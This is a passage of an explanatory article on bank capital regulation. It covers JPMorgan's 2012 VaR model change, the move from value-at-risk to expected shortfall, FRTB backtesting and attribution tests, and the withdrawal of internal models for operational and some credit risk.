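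Frésard and colleagues did not test whether banks contaminated their results on purpose, and American banks were following their regulators' rule. When those regulators proposed clean data in 2006, most of the leading banks agreed that it made more sense but said it would be extremely burdensome.

### JPMorgan's new model

The clearest example of a bank lowering its own risk figure is JPMorgan Chase in 2012. That year its Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The trades were so large that the press called the trader behind them the "London Whale". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) is the fullest account and draws on nearly 90,000 documents and on recorded calls. Key traders in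 London refused to be interviewed, so its account of their side comes mostly from what they wrote and said at the time.

In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to calculate required capital. Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the trading, proposed a $13 billion reduction, of which $7 billion would come from changing risk models and only $2 billion from cutting positions, the usual method. The VaR model accounted for just $0.5 billion of the plan.

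The need for a new VaR model became urgent in January, when the portfolio pushed the office over its VaR limit of $95 million and the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank-wide breach lasted four days. The bank raised its limit to $140 million until the end of the month, expecting to approve the new model by then. The Senate subcommittee found no significant action to reduce the VaR other than changing the model. When the new model took effect in late January, the portfolio's VaR fell by half. The traders kept buying, and the portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion over the quarter.

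In April the bank reported that the office's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million. On 10 May it went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million. Both figures were 95% VaRs, which the bank used for internal limits and public reports. Its capital depended on a 99% VaR, so the restatement shows how much the new model understated risk to managers and investors, but not how much capital the bank saved.

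Part of the drop came from a mistake. The bank's own review, published in January 2013, found that a formula error in a spreadsheet had lowered the VaR, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). The spreadsheet divided each change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the modeller had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended calculation gives 10/105, or 9.5%, and the spreadsheet's gives 10/210, or 4.8%. The error halved every measured change and may explain much of the fall in VaR.

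The subcommittee concluded that a key reason for building the new model was to get lower risk figures, and the evidence for this is good. Patrick Hagan, who built the model, had never designed a VaR model before and said that Martin-Artajo had put a lot of pressure on him to finish quickly. In March Martin-Artajo said that the office had challenged the VaR method and had "the model changed".

Someone can want a lower risk figure and also believe it is correct. The traders, the risk managers and Hagan all thought the old model overstated risk. Hagan described the method behind the new model as conservative and expected it to give higher figures. He also pointed out that losses had not exceeded the old model's VaR on any day in the previous year, when a 95% model should have produced about a dozen exceptions. This was weaker evidence than he thought, because a calm year or extra income in the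 profit figure could also have produced that record.

The wish for a lower VaR probably helped the mistake survive. The bank's review found some evidence that the group responsible for checking models had sped up under pressure and become more willing to overlook flaws. According to Calleam's summary of the review, the group knew that staff ran the calculation by hand in spreadsheets and called the process "error prone", but approved the model anyway and never checked whether the office had automated the calculation. If the mistake had doubled the VaR and prolonged the breach, someone would have looked for it, but it halved the VaR when everyone was hoping for a lower figure.

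The office treated another risk measure similarly. This measure estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad conditions, and the estimate rose from $2 billion in early January to $6.3 billion in late February. A senior risk manager wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The bank's central modelling team replied that its model had not changed and that the portfolio had grown by $33 billion. Hagan then sent an email with the subject "Optimizing regulatory capital", in which he suggested assigning positions to whichever of two capital measures would give the lowest total. The portfolio later lost almost exactly $6.3 billion, which is partly a coincidence because the measure estimates losses in a bad case, not expected losses.

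Traders also understated the losses themselves. Dealers quote a range of prices for credit derivatives, and the office had normally valued its positions near the middle of the range. In late January it began picking prices that made its losses look smaller. By 16 March it had reported losses of $161 million for the year, but mid-range prices would have put them at $593 million. In July the bank added $660 million to its first-quarter losses after concluding that the London staff had not valued the positions in good faith. Mispricing like this could make a backtest unreliable even if the VaR were accurate, because the bank would control the reported losses as well as the forecast.

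JPMorgan's public disclosures did not help outsiders spot the change to its risk model. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure* reproduces the bank's later defence to the US securities regulator. The bank argued that it had no model change to disclose because the new model was an "interim change" that it had reversed before filing its quarterly report in May. By that reasoning, a bank could use a model that gave lower risk estimates for most of a quarter without having to disclose it.

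In January the bank sent its main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, routine notices that the new model would sharply lower the portfolio's VaR, but the agency did not ask why. The subcommittee recommended investigating any model that substantially lowers a bank's reported risk. A supervisor could have investigated this one without deciding which model was better, because the VaR had halved almost overnight while the positions were growing.

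## Why did regulators replace value-at-risk with expected shortfall?

A bank can report a low risk figure even when its model is sound and its calculations are correct, because value-at-risk (VaR) ignores how much the bank loses on its worst days. Suppose a position has a 0.9% chance of losing $1 billion and otherwise breaks even. Its 99% VaR is zero because the chance of any loss is below 1%, and it would still be zero if the possible loss were $100 billion.

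Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst x% of cases, and the Basel rules now set x at 2.5. For this position, those cases are the 0.9% in which the bank loses $1 billion and another 1.6% in which it loses nothing. The 97.5% ES is therefore 0.9/2.5 of $1 billion, or $360 million, and it grows in proportion to the possible loss.

Backtesting would not expose the problem. If the bank ran this risk every trading day, it would expect 2.25 exceptions a year, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from an accurate model. It would usually stay in the green zone while losing more than $2 billion a year. A better model would not help, because the bank's VaR would already be correct.

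### Risks beyond the threshold

A bank can build such a position by selling protection against rare events, such as options that pay out only if share prices crash, or insurance against bond defaults. The premiums come in steadily, and the losses fall in the 1% of cases that VaR leaves out. A trader with a VaR limit can sell more and more protection against the same event without using up any of the limit.

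Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, modelled an investor who has to keep the chance of a large loss below a set level. This investor often invested more in risky assets than one with no limit, and lost more in the worst markets. Insuring against moderate losses was enough to satisfy the limit, so the investor left the most extreme losses uninsured.

A bank's VaR can also rise when it spreads its risk. The table compares the $1 billion position with ten independent positions that each have a 0.9% chance of losing $100 million.

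| Portfolio | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES |
|---|---|---|
| One position that may lose $1 billion | $0 | $360 million |
| Ten independent positions that may each lose $100 million | $100 million | $114 million |

The ten positions are safer because the chance of losing the whole $1 billion is negligible. But there is an 8.6% chance that at least one of them fails, which is above VaR's cutoff probability. Diversifying therefore raises VaR from zero to $100 million but cuts ES by about two-thirds.

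*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four conditions that a risk measure should meet. A portfolio that always loses more should count as riskier, doubling every position should double the risk, and adding a dollar of cash should reduce the risk by a dollar. VaR meets these three but fails the fourth, which is that the risk of a combined portfolio should never exceed the sum of the risks of its parts. The paper notes that if a firm's capital requirement violated this condition, the firm might split into separate affiliates to reduce the requirement. Acerbi and Tasche later proved that ES meets all four.

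The flaw matters mainly for rare, large losses. When results are normally distributed, VaR does reward diversification, as in the earlier example, where two desks with VaRs of $10 million each have a combined VaR of about $14 million.

### From stressed VaR to the trading-book review

Regulators first tried to repair VaR. After banks' models reacted too slowly in the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee added stressed VaR in its 2009 package, known as Basel 2.5. Banks calculated stressed VaR for their current positions using price moves from a year of severe stress. They then multiplied VaR and stressed VaR by at least three each and added the results. A bank with a VaR of $100 million and a stressed VaR of $250 million had to hold at least $1.05 billion in capital, up from $300 million under the old rule.

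Stressed VaR dealt with the slow reaction, because it was already high when a crisis began. But it made banks hold capital twice for much of the same risk, and it still ignored the size of losses beyond the threshold. The Committee began a wider overhaul, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, with a consultation in 2012. The final standards came out in January 2016, and Markets Media reported that banks were already worried about getting their models approved. The Committee revised the standards in 2019 and eventually moved the start date to January 2023.

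The new rules replaced both VaR figures with a single ES that reflects a period of stress. The Committee lowered the confidence level from 99% to 97.5% at the same time, which kept capital for an ordinary portfolio about where it was. If results are normally distributed, the 97.5% ES is the height of the normal curve at the threshold divided by the share of cases beyond it:

ES = 0.0584 / 0.025 = 2.34 standard deviations

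Under a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, almost identical to the 97.5% ES. Under the fatter-tailed distribution that Campbell used, ES is about 5% higher than VaR. For the $1 billion position, ES is $360 million and VaR is zero. The change of measure therefore raises capital mostly for positions with rare, large losses that VaR misses.

ES is harder to estimate than VaR because it depends on a few extreme observations. In a 250-day price history, the 97.5% ES is roughly the average of the six largest losses. If those losses averaged $30 million, raising one of them to $200 million would nearly double the ES but hardly change the third-largest loss, which is roughly the 99% VaR. Neither measure reflects a disaster that is absent from the price history.

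### How a bank calculates the new figure

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* still lets banks choose between historical and Monte Carlo simulation but restricts them more than before in three areas.

Banks can no longer assume that they could sell or hedge every position within ten days. The rule sets a period for each kind of price, from 10 days for the shares of large companies to 120 days for some credit products, and scales a ten-day ES up by the square root of time. For a position that depends only on the credit spreads of risky companies, the period is 60 days, so the ES is √6, or about 2.45, times the ten-day figure.

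The bank must also calculate the loss for a year of stress. Many prices have no history going back to the last crisis, so the bank uses a smaller set of prices that does, and then scales the result up:

ES = stressed ES on the smaller set × (current ES on the full set ÷ current ES on the smaller set)

Banks calculate expected shortfall (ES) in a stress year for a smaller set of risk factors, then multiply it by the ratio of current ES for all risk factors to current ES for the smaller set. If these three ES figures are $80 million, $50 million and $40 million, the result is $100 million. The stress year is the 12 months that would have been worst for the current portfolio, in data going back at least to 2007. The smaller set must capture at least 75% of the full ES.

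Finally, the rule halves the benefit that banks can claim for diversification between markets. A bank calculates ES for its whole portfolio and separately for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads. If ES is $100 million for the whole portfolio and the separate figures add up to $160 million, the bank uses the midpoint, $130 million. The Committee had allowed more offsetting between markets in 1996.

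### Scoring a forecast

The new measure has a cost of its own. A supervisor who wants honest forecasts would like a scoring rule under which the truthful forecast gets the best score on average. A risk measure is elicitable if such a rule exists, and VaR is. If v is the reported 99% VaR and L is the day's loss, one suitable rule, in which lower scores are better, is

score = 0.01 × v + (the amount by which L exceeds v, if any)

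Suppose a bank's daily results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10 million, so its true VaR is $23.3 million. With amounts in millions, and lower scores being better, the bank scores 0.267 on average if it reports the true VaR, 0.308 if it reports a fifth less, and 0.287 if it reports a fifth more. A bank's costs under pre-commitment had the same form.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) showed that no scoring rule does this for ES alone. The running example shows why. A portfolio that is certain to lose $360 million has an ES of $360 million, the same as the position with a 0.9% chance of losing $1 billion. If a rule made $360 million the best report for both, it would also be the best report for a bank that tossed a coin to decide which to hold, because the bank's expected score for any report would be the average of the expected scores for the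 two holdings. But the ES of the coin toss is $475 million, because its worst 2.5% of cases consist of a 0.45% chance of losing $1 billion and a 2.05% chance of losing $360 million.

Fissler and Ziegel (2016), in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle*, found a way round this. ES is elicitable together with VaR, so a supervisor can score the pair. Patton, Ziegel and Chen (2019) used a simple version in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)*. If v is the 97.5% VaR and e is the ES, then up to a constant

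score = [v + (the amount by which L exceeds v, if any) / 0.025] / e + ln e

The average value of the expression in square brackets is lowest when v is the true VaR, and that lowest value is the true ES. For the $1 billion position, v is zero and the average is 0.9% of $1 billion divided by 0.025, or $360 million. When v is correct, the whole score is lowest on average when e equals the true ES. The VaR forecast marks where the tail starts, so forecasting the average loss beyond it becomes an ordinary scoring problem.

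### Testing ES directly

In *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Székely (2014) argued that ES can be backtested, though many people had taken Gneiting's result to mean that it could not. They said a scoring rule is useful for choosing between models, but a supervisor checking one model needs only a statistic that behaves predictably when the model is right. Basel's exception count for VaR had never used a scoring rule either.

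They proposed three tests. Two of them start from the days on which the loss exceeded the 97.5% VaR. With T days in the record,

Z₁ = 1 − the average of (loss / reported ES) over those days

Z₂ = 1 − the sum of (loss / reported ES) over those days / (0.025 × T)

Both should be close to zero if the bank's figures are right, and negative if it has understated its risk. Suppose a bank reports a daily ES of $50 million all year and has eight such days, with an average loss of $70 million. Then Z₁ is −0.40 and Z₂ is −0.79. Acerbi and Székely suggested that a Z₂ below −0.7 over 250 days could trigger a warning, and that −1.8 could mark the red zone. An accurate model would set off the warning about 5% of the time.

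Z₁ measures only the size of the losses. A bank with 20 such days a year and an average loss equal to its ES gets a perfect Z₁ of zero, although it has about three times as many bad days as it should. Its Z₂ is −2.2, so Z₂ is the better test for a supervisor who can use only one. The remaining test compares each day's result with the whole range of outcomes the bank had predicted, so the bank must store far more data.

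Basel adopted none of these. A bank's capital depends on its 97.5% ES, but supervisors still backtest its 99% one-day VaR. That backtest can miss errors in the size of losses beyond VaR, which ES was meant to capture. Suppose a bank knows that the chance of a loss on the running example's position is 0.9% but wrongly believes that it would lose only $100 million. It would calculate an ES of $36 million instead of $360 million, while its VaR would still correctly be zero. Counting exceptions could not reveal the mistake, but Z₁ would drop to about −27 after a single loss.

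The exception count is familiar and still simple, which was a reason for choosing it in 1996. But a supervisor could calculate Z₂ from figures that banks already produce, so the case for leaving that test out altogether seems weak.

### Stricter counting, with the same penalties

The bank-wide test keeps the three zones of 1996, with a lower minimum multiplier.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Increase over the minimum |
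|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | none |
| 5 | Yellow | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | Yellow | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | Yellow | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | Yellow | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | Yellow | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 33% |

The increases are almost the same as before in percentage terms, but the Basel Committee tightened how exceptions are counted. Banks must leave fees and commissions out of their results, compare their VaR with both actual and hypothetical outcomes, and report whichever count of exceptions is higher. A day on which the bank can't produce a figure counts as an exception. These rules remove most of the help banks used to get from contaminated profits.

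Regulators now require backtests of the model for each trading desk as well as for the whole bank. A desk must stop using its model and move to the standardised approach if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. An accurate model would produce 2.5 and 6.25 exceptions on average.

These limits are loose. The error rates in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* imply that a desk could report its 95% VaR as its 99% VaR and stay within the limit of 12 exceptions in about half of all years. If its results were normally distributed, it would be understating its 99% VaR by 29%. A stricter limit would fail some accurate desks. A bank with 50 accurate desks would expect about five of them to have five or more exceptions in a given year by chance.

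### Comparing the model with the trading desk's own prices

The new profit-and-loss attribution test checks a model on ordinary days as well as bad ones. A bank usually has two sets of pricing systems. Traders value their positions with detailed models, while the risk department often uses simpler versions with fewer prices. Every day, the test compares the hypothetical profit, which the trading systems calculate for unchanged positions, with the profit the risk model would have calculated from the same day's market moves.

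Suppose a desk owns a company's bonds and has sold government bonds as a hedge, and its risk model treats both as depending on a single interest rate. The model would show almost no profit or loss on most days, while the desk's actual results changed with the company's creditworthiness. A backtest might take years to reveal that the model omits credit risk, but the attribution test could reveal it in months.

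The test compares the two series over 250 days using two statistics. The Spearman correlation measures how similarly they rank the days. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. A gap of 0.09 means that, for some level of profit, one series has about 22 more days below that level than the other.

| Result | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | Consequence for the desk |
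|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80 | below 0.09 | Keeps its model |
| Amber | neither green nor red | neither green nor red | Keeps its model, but the bank pays a surcharge |
| Red | below 0.70, or | above 0.12 | Moves to the standardised approach |

The surcharge offsets part of what the bank saves by using models. If models save the bank $80 million and a quarter of its modelled business is in the amber zone, the surcharge is half of a quarter of $80 million, or $10 million.

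Banks objected that the test penalizes desks that hedge well, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose the risk model's daily profit differs from the trading system's by a random error of about $0.5 million. On a desk whose results typically vary by $10 million a day, the correlation between the two profit figures is above 0.99. If hedging reduces that variation to $0.5 million, the correlation drops to about 0.69, which is in the red zone, even though the model is as accurate as before and the desk is much safer.

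### Risks with too little data

Some assets trade so rarely that a bank can't model their prices reliably. The Basel Committee now requires a bank to find real prices, from trades or firm quotes, before it may include a risk factor in its expected shortfall. The bank needs at least 100 of these prices from the past year, or at least 24 with no fewer than four in any 90-day period. The Committee bars models altogether for securitisations, the repackaged loans at the centre of the 2008 crisis.

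If a factor fails, the bank must hold capital against a stress scenario for it that is at least as severe as the ES standard. If the bank can't produce a scenario that satisfies the supervisor, it must assume the largest possible loss. It is sensible that those who can't support an estimate should bear the burden of uncertainty, but in practice the capital requirement depends on access to data as well as on risk. Banks told the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the derivatives industry's trade body, that two banks with identical positions could face different requirements because one had bought more price data. Their comments appear in ISDA's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book* (2024), a study with the consultancy EY.

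### The output floor

The output floor limits how far models can reduce a bank's required capital. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets once with its approved models and once with the standardised approaches, and the total it uses must be at least 72.5% of the standardised total. The floor works even if no test detects a flawed model, because it doesn't depend on the record of exceptions.

The floor also weakens the incentive to build a good model. Suppose a bank's loans come to $900 billion under the standardised approach and $600 billion under its models, and its trading book comes to $100 billion and $50 billion. The standardised total is $1,000 billion, so the floor is $725 billion. The bank's total is $650 billion if it uses models for everything and $700 billion if it uses the standardised approach for trading. Both totals are below the floor, so the trading model doesn't reduce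 the bank's capital requirement. Several banks in ISDA's 2024 study expected to be in this position because their loan books were so large.

### The rules in late 2026

The United States has not yet put the trading-book reforms into force. Its first proposal, in 2023, met what Debevoise (2026), a law firm, calls "significant backlash". The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued a second proposal on 19 March 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), the second proposal would replace VaR with a measure based on ES, which "better accounts for tail risk", and make the standardised approach the fallback.

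The US version makes the model tests easier. A desk that fails backtesting would immediately have to stop using its model, but Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that failing the attribution test would have no automatic consequences for the first three years. This delay would help well-hedged desks, which the test treats harshly, but it would also leave exception counts as the main automatic check on each desk during that period.

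Comments on the US proposal closed on 18 June. The agencies had proposed no start date (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*), and ISDA was still lobbying for changes ahead of a final rule in its 31 July update. ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) estimates that the proposal would raise market-risk capital at the eight US banks classed as globally systemically important by 89% if they used only the standardised approach, and by 30% if they kept their current model approvals. The figures come from banks that ISDA represents, but the gap between the two estimates gives American banks a strong reason to keep their models.

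Japan and Canada already apply the new rules, the EU is aiming for 2027, and the UK will phase in the models option into 2028, according to Numerix's *2026 Regulatory Shifts*. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published final rules in January 2026 and has since proposed easing them. Pithia and Lagan, in *FRTB regulation*, report that it too wants three years of monitoring for the attribution test. In May, Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, reported that the Commission planned to start work on permanent changes later that year to keep European banks on equal terms with American ones. By early December, dealers wanted the EU to adopt most of the US framework, according to Wilkes (2026), in *Made in Europe*. At the end of August 2026, the Basel Committee's published standard still contained the original attribution test, with immediate consequences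 for desks that fail it.

Few banks plan to use models under the new rules. ISDA's 2024 study covered 26 banks and found that those keeping models expected to use them for 15% to 40% of their trading books, compared with an average of 85% under Basel 2.5. Eighteen of the 26 cited the treatment of risk factors with too little data as a reason, and thirteen cited the attribution test. A Risk.net report on the same research, *Study finds just 10 banks plan to apply for FRTB models*, said at least ten banks worldwide would apply.

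Banks have an interest in calling the tests too hard, but many have accepted the standardised approach rather than pay to pass them. Bank of Montreal and UBS, both already under the new rules, chose it, though they hope their regulators will follow the softer US approach (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Wilkes (2026) reported in November, in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, that risk managers expect easier rules to bring only a few desks back to internal models. Most of the banks in ISDA's study will keep using VaR to manage their trading, but where VaR no longer sets capital, supervisors cannot raise a capital multiplier when its forecasts fail.

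## What happened to bank models whose predictions were too rare to test?

Every test so far relies on the trading book producing a profit or loss each day. Banks also lose money to fraud, lawsuits, failed computer systems and clerical errors, which regulators group together as operational risk. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) note in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* that the term caught on after the collapse of Barings, whose hidden trading losses seemed to be neither market risk nor credit risk. Small operational losses, such as card fraud, happen every day. Losses large enough to make a bank fail are rare, and capital is mainly meant to cover those.

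Under Basel II, the Basel Committee's 2004 overhaul of the Accord, a bank could use its own model to calculate its capital for operational risk. This option, the advanced measurement approach, required the bank to estimate the total annual loss it would exceed in only one year out of a thousand. A bank with an accurate figure has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without exceeding it. A bank that mistakenly reports its once-in-100-years loss still has a 90% chance of doing so, so ten years of results would barely help a supervisor tell the two banks apart.

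### How banks built the figure

The rules, restated in the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), let each bank choose its statistical method but required it to use four kinds of information.

A bank needed at least five years of its own loss records, or three when it began modelling, and typically recorded every loss above about €10,000. Few banks have suffered a billion-dollar fraud, so they also had to use outside data, from public reports or from records that banks pooled. Experienced managers and risk specialists wrote scenarios for severe losses and estimated how bad they might be. The bank then adjusted for its current business and controls. A bank that had just repaired a weak payment system, for example, could report lower risk before its loss record improved. The rules told banks to check the scenarios against actual losses over time, but for the most severe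 ones that could take many decades.

Most banks calculated their capital from a frequency distribution and a severity distribution. The frequency distribution gives the chance of each possible number of losses in a year. It is usually a Poisson distribution, which assumes that losses arrive independently at a steady average rate. The severity distribution gives the chance that a loss exceeds any particular size. A computer simulates a year by drawing a number of losses from the first distribution and a size for each loss from the second, then adding up the sizes. After a million simulated years, the capital figure is roughly the 1,000th-largest total. The rules sorted losses into eight business lines and seven types of event, so a bank could have up to 56 of these calculations. It had to add the results together unless it could justify assuming that the bad years would not all coincide.

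### The same records, several answers

Suppose a bank has 100 losses a year, of which half exceed $100,000 and one in a hundred exceeds $5 million. The sizes of these losses could fit either a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss is normally distributed, or a Pareto distribution, in which very large losses become rarer much more slowly as size increases. For any given loss size, the two distributions differ by less than three percentage points in the share of losses above that size, so five years of records, or 500 losses, would often be too few to tell which is right.

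If a bank has 100 losses a year, a loss that happens once in a thousand years is one in 100,000. That loss is about $130 million under the lognormal distribution and about $1.2 billion under the Pareto, nine times as much.

Real loss records showed a similar gap. De Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan (2007), in *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, took the 2001 losses of six large international banks and simulated a million years of losses for each bank. The table gives the median bank's annual loss as a share of its assets, with the number of losses per year modelled as Poisson. The last row uses only losses the banks had recorded.

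| Severity distribution | Exceeded once in 20 years | Once in 100 years | Once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto tail | 0.066% | 0.117% | 0.468% |
| Lognormal tail | 0.047% | 0.056% | 0.070% |
| Recorded losses only | 0.047% | 0.053% | 0.058% |

For the loss exceeded once in 20 years, which a patient supervisor could begin to check, the Pareto figure is 1.4 times the lognormal one. For the loss exceeded once in 1,000 years, it is 6.7 times as large. A bank with $500 billion of assets would need $2.3 billion of capital under the Pareto assumption and $350 million under the lognormal. The gap narrowed, to 0.400% against 0.273%, with a frequency model that let the number of losses vary more. The researchers could not rule out either tail with a year of data, but expected more years to help.

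Even with more data, models could still disagree widely. *A Tale of Tails* (Dutta and Perry, 2006) used records from seven banks with at least 1,000 losses each. It found that different models gave "vastly different capital estimates" for the same bank, and some that fitted the records well put the required capital above 100% of the bank's assets. One flexible distribution, the g-and-h, gave reasonable estimates at all seven banks, with a median of 0.79% of assets, and Dutta and Perry concluded that operational risk could be modelled. But they counted an estimate as reasonable if it was less than 3% of assets, a limit they admitted was arbitrary. They had no outcomes to compare the estimates against, so they had to judge a model partly by whether its estimate matched what people already expected.

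### Why the Committee withdrew the approach

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to abolish banks' own models of operational risk. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) cites the models' "inherent complexity" and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks hard to compare and eroded confidence in their capital ratios. The Committee made its final decision in December 2017. Its *Finalising Basel III* (2017) adds that capital had not covered some banks' losses in the financial crisis, and that the sources of those losses, including fines for misconduct, were hard to predict with internal models.

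The replacement is a single formula for all banks. It starts from a base amount that rises with the bank's income, and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the bank's average annual operational losses over ten years:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average annual loss / base)^0.8)

The formula uses no probability estimates. A bank with €20 billion of income, as the formula measures it, has a base of €2.97 billion. If it loses an average of €198 million a year, the multiplier is one and the bank holds the base amount. Doubling the losses would raise its capital by 24%, and halving them would lower it by 17%.

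### What the industry said against the formula

Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), who worked on operational risk at the banks Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, made the best case against the proposal in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*. They described two banks of the same size that discover the same weakness. One spends heavily to fix it and the other does nothing, yet under the proposal both keep roughly the same capital requirement for many years. The old approach at least let the first bank argue that its risk had fallen.

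This objection seems right, and national choices have strengthened it. Regulators may fix the multiplier at one, as the EU and the UK have done, so even a decade of lower losses would not reduce a bank's charge there. ORX, an industry body for operational risk, tracks which countries count loss history. But a bank that fixes its weakness still avoids the losses. A supervisor would also have had to decide whether the improvement was real, relying mostly on evidence from the bank.

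Mignola and colleagues also calculated that the proposed formula's results for two banks of similar size at opposite extremes of risk would differ by at most 50%, even though the banks' true thousand-year losses could differ by a factor of more than 30. In their simulations, the formula's results varied more than those of a simple internal model. However, they generated the losses from a lognormal distribution and then fitted a lognormal model to them, so the simulations did not test the choice of distribution, which produces the ninefold gap in the example above. They conceded that banks do not have enough data to estimate a once-in-a-thousand-years loss with any precision. They wanted to keep internal models but use a less extreme standard and industry benchmarks.

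Peters and colleagues objected that one huge loss entering the average could more than double a bank's capital from one year to the next, without any change in its risk. The final formula dropped the extra weight that the 2016 proposal gave to large losses, which should reduce the jumps. Peters and colleagues also warned that banks would have a reason to ignore losses, split them up or record them under another heading. That is a fair worry, but banks already had the same reason when they fed their own loss records into their own models.

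Banks kept the models for other uses. Risk.net's *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reported that banks would use them to calculate the extra capital that supervisors set for each bank. ORX (2024) describes banks adapting the models for everyday risk management. A questionable estimate does less harm in these uses than it would in the minimum capital requirement.

### Loans, where the answer takes years

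Credit risk models are harder to test than trading risk models but easier to test than operational risk models. A loan made today may default in five years or never, but a bank with thousands of loans sees some defaults every year. Basel II let approved banks use their own ratings to calculate required capital. These ratings estimated each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. In the advanced version, the bank also estimated how much of the loan it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

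Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans and gives each a 1% chance of default, when the true chance is 1.5%. The bank expects 10 defaults a year but will average 15. If defaults were independent, a supervisor who challenged the model whenever there were 16 or more defaults would challenge an accurate model in about 5% of years and catch this error in about 43%. With 10,000 loans, the error would be clear within a year. But defaults are not independent, because recessions cause many borrowers to default at once, so a bank can always question whether its model was wrong or the year was bad.

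Germany's adoption of Basel II in 2007 gave researchers a way to answer that question. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used loan-by-loan records from the Bundesbank, the German central bank. Banks could choose between their own ratings and a traditional approach with prescribed weights, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute. The large banks that chose their own ratings moved their loan portfolios over in stages, so for a time each had some loans whose ratings determined its capital requirement and others whose ratings did not, all in the same economy.

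Banks systematically under-reported risk, especially when they had more to gain. In the working-paper version of their study, Behn and colleagues found that default rates exceeded banks' predictions by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so if a bank predicted that 1% of loans would default, between 1.5% and 2% did. Loans made under the banks' own ratings defaulted more often than other loans but had lower capital requirements. They also had higher interest rates, which suggests that loan officers knew about risks the ratings left out.

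Under Basel's formula for company loans, with standard assumptions about maturity and losses after default, a bank needs about $74 million of capital for $1 billion of loans with a 1% chance of default, and $92 million if the chance is 2%. Reporting 1% instead of 2% cuts the required capital by about a fifth.

The interest rates are the strongest evidence, since a bank that had honestly misjudged the risk would have had no reason to charge more. They aren't proof, because banks and supervisors agreed on the order in which portfolios moved, and the early ones may have differed in ways the records don't capture. The study still suggests that frequent outcomes alone are not a sufficient safeguard. Defaults were common enough for researchers to find the error afterwards, but by then supervisors had approved the ratings and the banks had held less capital.

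The 2017 reforms were strictest for loans that rarely default. A bank that lends to 200 large companies, each with a 0.05% chance of default a year, expects one default in ten years. If the true chance were twice as high, the bank would still have a 37% chance of seeing no defaults in five years. The Committee wrote that such assets "cannot be modelled reliably or robustly". For loans to financial institutions and to companies in groups with revenue above €500 million, banks may still estimate the chance of default, but the regulator sets the share of the loan assumed to be lost in a default. That share is harder to estimate because banks can observe it only after a default. The Committee removed models altogether for shareholdings outside the trading book, and set minimum values for banks' estimates where it still allowed models.

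### Did rarity decide which models survived?

Taken together, the Basel standards suggest that regulators cut back the use of banks' own models where outcomes were rare but kept them where outcomes were frequent.

| Risk | How often results arrive | What the bank may still model |
|---|---|---|
| Trading positions with regular prices | Every trading day | Expected shortfall, with backtests |
| Trading positions with too few prices | Irregularly | Not part of the main model; a stress scenario instead |
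| Loans to households and smaller companies | Many defaults a year | Chance of default and share lost |
| Loans to large companies and banks | Often no defaults for years | Chance of default only |
| Operational risk | Severe losses decades apart | Nothing in the minimum requirement |

Rarity doesn't explain every decision to drop a model. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) also announced the end of models for credit valuation adjustment, the change in a derivative's value when the other party becomes less creditworthy. Markets reprice the credit risk of many of those parties daily, so complexity is a better explanation than rarity in that case. The March 2026 US proposal would drop internal models for all credit risk as well as operational risk, although household loans produce plenty of defaults to test models against.

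The Committee also cited complexity and poor comparability when it dropped operational-risk models. Both matter, but they can't fully explain the decision. In 2013, banks' trading models gave widely different answers for identical portfolios, and the Committee responded by keeping the models and adding tests. It had no equivalent test for a loss expected once in a thousand years. Operational-risk models could disagree indefinitely, because such losses were too rare to show which models were wrong.

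*Reining in capital models is bad for risk management*, a Risk.net editorial, attributed the decision to a general loss of faith in models after 2008. That helps to explain why regulators tightened the rules on all models, but not why they restricted trading models less than operational-risk models. Hinchliffe's *The death of one thousand flowers or the AMA reborn?* blamed regulators as well as banks. Mignola and colleagues similarly complained that countries had applied the rules differently, which would have made banks' figures diverge even if the modelling had been sound.

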